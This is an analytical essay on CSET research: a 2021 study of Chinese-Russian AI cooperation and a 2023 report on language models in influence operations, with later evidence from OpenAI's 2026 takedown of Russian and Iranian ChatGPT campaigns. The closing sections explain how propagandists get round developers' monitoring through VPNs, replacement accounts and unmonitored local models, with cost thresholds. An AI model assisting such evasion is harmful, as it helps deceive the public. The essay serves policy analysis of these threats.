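China and Russia declared 2020 and 2021 years of cooperation on scientific and technological innovation, with AI among the priorities, which alarmed some American observers. *Headline or Trend Line?* used published data to check a political claim about Chinese-Russian cooperation on AI. CSET published the study in August 2021, four months before the RICHDATA briefs. Sedova wrote it with Margarita Konaev, Andrew Imbrie, Ryan Fedasiuk, Emily S. Weinstein and James Dunham. She is listed fifth in a byline that isn't alphabetical, so she probably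 did not lead the work.

Konaev and her co-authors measured cooperation by counting AI-related research papers in English with both Chinese and Russian authors, and by adding up private investment in AI between the two countries. CSET's summary gives a total of 296 joint papers from 2010 to 2019, less than 0.1% of China's output on AI and about 2% of Russia's. There were 14 times as many joint papers in 2019 as in 2010, but that growth was from a small base, since the total implies fewer than 20 in 2010.

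American and Chinese researchers wrote nearly 129 times as many AI papers together as Chinese and Russian researchers did, and 52 times as many as American and Russian researchers did. Russians had therefore published more than twice as many AI papers with Americans as with Chinese colleagues, despite the Russian and Chinese governments' announcements about cooperation.

Investment between China and Russia totaled $879 million across 12 deals from 2016 to 2019, plus five deals of undisclosed value. Most of the money went from Russia to China. Konaev and her co-authors call the trend upward, but the yearly figures are too erratic to support this. Investment rose from $182 million in 2016 to $517 million in 2017, then fell to $100 million in 2018 and $80 million in 2019. There were no disclosed deals in 2020. Investment passed $300 million in January 2021, so the claimed trend depends heavily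 on that month. By comparison, American investment in Chinese AI was $1.3 billion in 2020 alone, even after a steep decline.

The data therefore only partly supported the official claims. Research cooperation between China and Russia was growing, but it was small compared with either country's cooperation with the United States. In an article about a warning from the head of US Strategic Command, Breaking Defense said the study "details the increasing cooperation" between the two countries. That is accurate, but the small scale of the cooperation was at least as important a finding.

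The study could have missed a good deal of cooperation, because it left out papers in Chinese and Russian and neither measure would pick up secret military projects. Konaev and her co-authors acknowledge that their data cover only part of the relationship and don't allow a definitive judgement. The figures also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so they are a poor guide to cooperation since then.

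*Comrades in Tweets* (Gabuev and Kovachich, 2021), published the same summer, reached a similar conclusion about propaganda: Chinese and Russian propagandists broadly shared goals and tactics but tended to work separately, and closer coordination would face considerable barriers.

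## The joint report with OpenAI and Stanford on language models and influence operations

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Sedova's last CSET publication, came out in January 2023. It resulted from a yearlong collaboration between CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that investigated influence operations. Goldstein and colleagues asked how language models might change such operations and what anyone could do about it.

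Josh Goldstein, the first of the six authors, wrote his Oxford doctoral thesis on foreign influence operations. He began the project as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford and continued it as a research fellow at CSET. He later led the 2024 study comparing GPT-3's propaganda with real propaganda. Girish Sastry worked at OpenAI, and Matthew Gentzel was a contractor there before moving to Longview Philanthropy. Micah Musser had worked with Sedova on the GPT-3 study. Renée DiResta came from the Stanford group, and by October 2025 she was an associate research professor at Georgetown, according to the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025).

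Sedova is last in the byline, which isn't alphabetical. The report doesn't identify who wrote each part, so there is no basis for crediting any particular part to her.

OpenAI contributed people who knew how developers build and release language models, but it also sells those models. Goldstein and his co-authors acknowledge that several of them work for AI developers and that this may bias their perspective. Even so, they say the most reliable way to keep large language models out of influence operations is not to build them, though they set this aside as extremely unlikely.

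### What the workshop can support

The team first wrote a white paper and sent it to 30 experts on disinformation and machine learning from industry and academia. The experts, including Andrew Lohn and John Bansemer of CSET, met for two days in October 2021. The team then spent several more months on research.

A workshop like this is a good way to find possibilities that one field would miss, because disinformation researchers know how operators get caught and engineers know what models may soon be able to do. They can also tell each other why a proposed defence wouldn't work. But their discussion can't establish how likely any of these possibilities is. Goldstein and his co-authors say the report does not represent a consensus of the participants, so the number of experts involved is not evidence for any particular claim in it.

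Sedova and her co-authors call the task "inherently speculative". They express high confidence in one rather modest judgement, that language models will be useful for influence operations, and say the exact uses are unclear.

The report relies partly on other researchers' experiments. In one, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. On some topics the legislators answered both kinds equally often, and on others they answered GPT-3's only slightly less often. This is good evidence that machine-written emails can pass as emails from constituents, but it doesn't show that propagandists will send them.

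### Actors, behaviour and content

The report uses a framework by the disinformation researcher Camille François that distinguishes between who runs a campaign (actors), how they run it (behaviour) and what they publish (content). One of these can be genuine when the others are not, as when fake accounts spread a true story.

The team expected the main change among actors to be an increase in their number, because cheaper writing lets smaller groups run campaigns. In October 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation in Idaho on Medicaid, and volunteers couldn't tell them from comments by people. A political group could do the same. The team also expected hired firms to become more important, since those that automate their writing may gain an advantage. Their involvement makes access to language models harder to control, because a marketing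 firm also has legitimate reasons to use one.

On behaviour, Sedova and her co-authors expected campaigns to grow in scale. Operators could also test messages on one platform before spreading them to others, and might use chatbots to argue with people one at a time. The chatbot forecast was bolder than the rest, since the report describes the models of 2022 as capable of little extended dialogue. Bots later did something similar in occupied Ukraine, where they replied to Telegram users.

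On content, the report predicted that language models would help propagandists who don't know their target's language or culture well to write more convincing messages. It also predicted that campaigns would be harder to discover. Investigators often find fake accounts because the accounts post identical text, but a language model can word every message differently.

Longer articles have caused operators other problems. The Inside Syria Media Center was a front for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Its invented journalists began to plagiarise each other, and an editor who had received one of their articles became suspicious. People linked to the Internet Research Agency later hired real freelance journalists instead, but some of them looked into the outlets they were writing for and the operation was discovered. Goldstein and colleagues thought a language model would let operators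 avoid both risks, because it can write an original article in seconds and operators wouldn't need to hire journalists who might look into the outlet.

The team listed several unknowns:

- which abilities useful for influence would emerge from ordinary AI research
- whether models built for propaganda would work better than general ones
- how much governments and others would invest in language models
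- whether governments or industries would develop norms against using them for propaganda
- when easy-to-use tools for generating text would become publicly available

OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two months before the report came out, with a free version that needed no technical skill, which largely settled the last of these.

### Four places to intervene

A propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a way to spread the text it produces and an audience that the text can influence. Goldstein and his co-authors looked for defences at each of these points. Their scheme is simpler than RICHDATA and starts earlier, when developers build the model. They judged each defence by whether it was technically possible, whether the institutions involved would adopt it, what harm it might do and how much it would help, but they did not endorse any of the defences.

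Developers could train models to stick more closely to facts. But many influence operations rely on true or unfalsifiable claims, and a more truthful model might make a propagandist more persuasive.

Developers could also restrict who uses their models and for what. This would make the best models harder for propagandists to get, but it could hurt legitimate users. It also requires developers to act together, because a propagandist whom one company turns away can go to another.

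Social media platforms could work with AI developers to identify the text and limit its spread. A platform can see that accounts are behaving suspiciously, and a developer may be able to tell whether its model wrote their posts. This would not help on platforms that refuse to take part, and it may not work in encrypted channels.

The last option is to teach people to recognise manipulation. This may reduce a campaign's effect, but it can also make people distrust things that are true. The report cites experiments in which people who had learned about deepfakes became more likely to think that real videos were fake.

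The team concluded that there was no "silver bullet" and that several defences would have to work together. That conclusion is reasonable, but a government or company with a limited budget couldn't use it to decide where to start.

### What AI saves a propagandist

The forecast that campaigns would multiply and grow depends partly on cost, and the report gives a simple test of when a language model saves money. Suppose a person can review L_r machine-written posts in an hour or write L_h posts themselves, and that a share p of the machine's posts is usable. If running the model costs almost nothing, it pays when

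L_r / L_h > 1/p

If one post in five is usable, 1/p is 5, so the person must be able to review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one.

Musser (2023) estimated these costs in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. He used press reports that Russian operations paid $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and expected 5 to 25 posts an hour, an average of about $0.44 per post. He assumed that prompting a model and reviewing its output is 2 to 10 times faster than writing, and that running the model costs about a cent per post.

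If a reviewer works six times faster than a writer, each machine-written post costs about 7 cents in labour and 1 cent in computing. If three posts in four are usable, each usable one costs about 11 cents, which saves 33 cents. A campaign of 10 million posts would save $3.3 million.

Musser ran 10,000 random combinations of his assumptions and got an average saving of $3 million, with a 95% range from $430,000 to $9.4 million. On average, the model began to save money once 25% of its output was usable. A campaign of 10 million posts is realistic for some governments. He estimated from Twitter's published data on accounts it had removed that Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each passed that number by the end of 2021.

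The saving is a large share of writing costs but small for a state. Musser cites an estimate that governments paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations in less than two years. He also notes that maintaining fake accounts often costs more than writing for them. His estimates are rough because the wages come from a handful of reports and the speed gains from studies of programmers.

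He also calculated that training a model from scratch, at GPT-3's estimated cost of $4.6 million, would pay off for propagandists only after about 410 million posts, because adapting a free model is much cheaper.

### The objection that supply isn't the problem

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about generative AI increasing the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation are overblown. On quantity, they say that false stories were already plentiful and cheap to produce. Demand and reach limit misinformation, so more text will not make much difference. In a statement published by the Oxford Internet Institute in *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, Simon said they were not dismissing all concerns but wanted to add "healthy scepticism" to the debate.

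Goldstein and colleagues cite some of the evidence for this view in the 2023 report itself. Research on the 2016 US election found that 1% of Twitter users saw 80% of the fake news. Another study found that interacting with Internet Research Agency accounts had no substantial effect on Twitter users' political attitudes.

They had answered this objection before it appeared, by arguing that mitigations must address demand as well as supply. They also noted that a campaign can succeed without persuading anyone, by distracting people from other news or making them doubt everything they read. But a distraction still has to reach people, so this only partly answers the objection. A better reply is that hiring people to argue individually with thousands of strangers was never cheap, so AI could make more of a difference in conversations than in articles or posts.

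Events since then have mostly favoured the sceptics. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) found that generative AI had not had the outsized effects predicted for the 2024 elections. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that AI had increased the speed and scale of influence operations, rather than their sophistication as researchers had expected. DiResta herself takes a middle position. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), she accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they influence public opinion.

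### Two campaigns that used ChatGPT

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind a Russian campaign and an Iranian one. Two campaigns are too few to confirm or refute the forecasts, but they show in some detail what their operators wanted from a language model.

The Russian operators controlled a Social Research Center in Latin America, which claimed to study the region's Indian diaspora and relations with India. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation.

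Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that the Russian and Iranian operators most commonly used ChatGPT to update their bosses. Bot Mutiny, a smaller news site, adds in *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign content. The 2023 report does not include such paperwork among the changes it lists in its summary of actors, behaviour and content.

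People in Latin America produced most of the center's published research, apparently without knowing that their employers were Russian. By hiring them, the operators took the risk that Goldstein and his co-authors thought AI would remove. Perhaps local staff gave the center contacts and credibility that a language model couldn't.

The Iranian campaign was closer to the forecasts. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve long articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets. It also thought the activity resembled the work of a commercial firm for hire, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

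The Iranian operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. The articles often drew little reaction too, but they had a potential audience, since one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. This fits the sceptics' point about distribution, because ChatGPT made the comments easy to produce without helping them reach readers.

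Johnson reports that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point scale of impact, where few campaigns rise above 1 or 2. In May 2026, for example, the Russian operators released a fake recording of a water company employee, who claimed that Bolivia's government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial, which shows that the story had spread far enough to worry officials, but not how many people believed it.

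OpenAI, quoted by Antoniuk, compared the two campaigns to "complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI now making some of the work easier. The 2023 report predicted that existing tactics would become more efficient and that new ones would emerge. The campaigns support the first prediction much more than the second.

### What a developer can see and control

OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models. The Russian operators may have written more of their material with another company's model, or with one on their own computers. DiResta reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to draft doctrine for their influence campaigns. Other activity is discovered without a developer's help. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seems to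 have used generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

Access controls are also easy to get around. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the operators there connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. If a company bans an account, the operator can open another. Musser assumed that this takes a worker half an hour to two hours and costs about $7 on average. If the operator's only alternative were to write everything by hand, the company would need about a 4% chance of catching each output to make a fairly reliable model not worth using.

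Downloadable models weaken this deterrent, because nobody can monitor a model that runs on the operator's own computer. Suppose 75% of the monitored model's output is usable, compared with 70% for a free downloadable model. In the example above, switching to the free model raises the cost of a usable post by less than a cent, or about $80,000 over 10 million posts. Monitoring can't cost operators more than that, because they would switch.

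Musser gives a higher limit of $740,000 for this case, which is hard to reconcile with his other estimate of less than $250,000 when the free model is only 90% as good. But even $740,000 is far less than the $3 million the operator saves by using AI.

Tighter restrictions could therefore push determined operators towards models that nobody can monitor, but they may still stop people who don't want the trouble of running their own model. Musser thought propagandists might stay with convenient tools even when switching would save money, and the Russian and Iranian operators were still using ChatGPT more than three years later.
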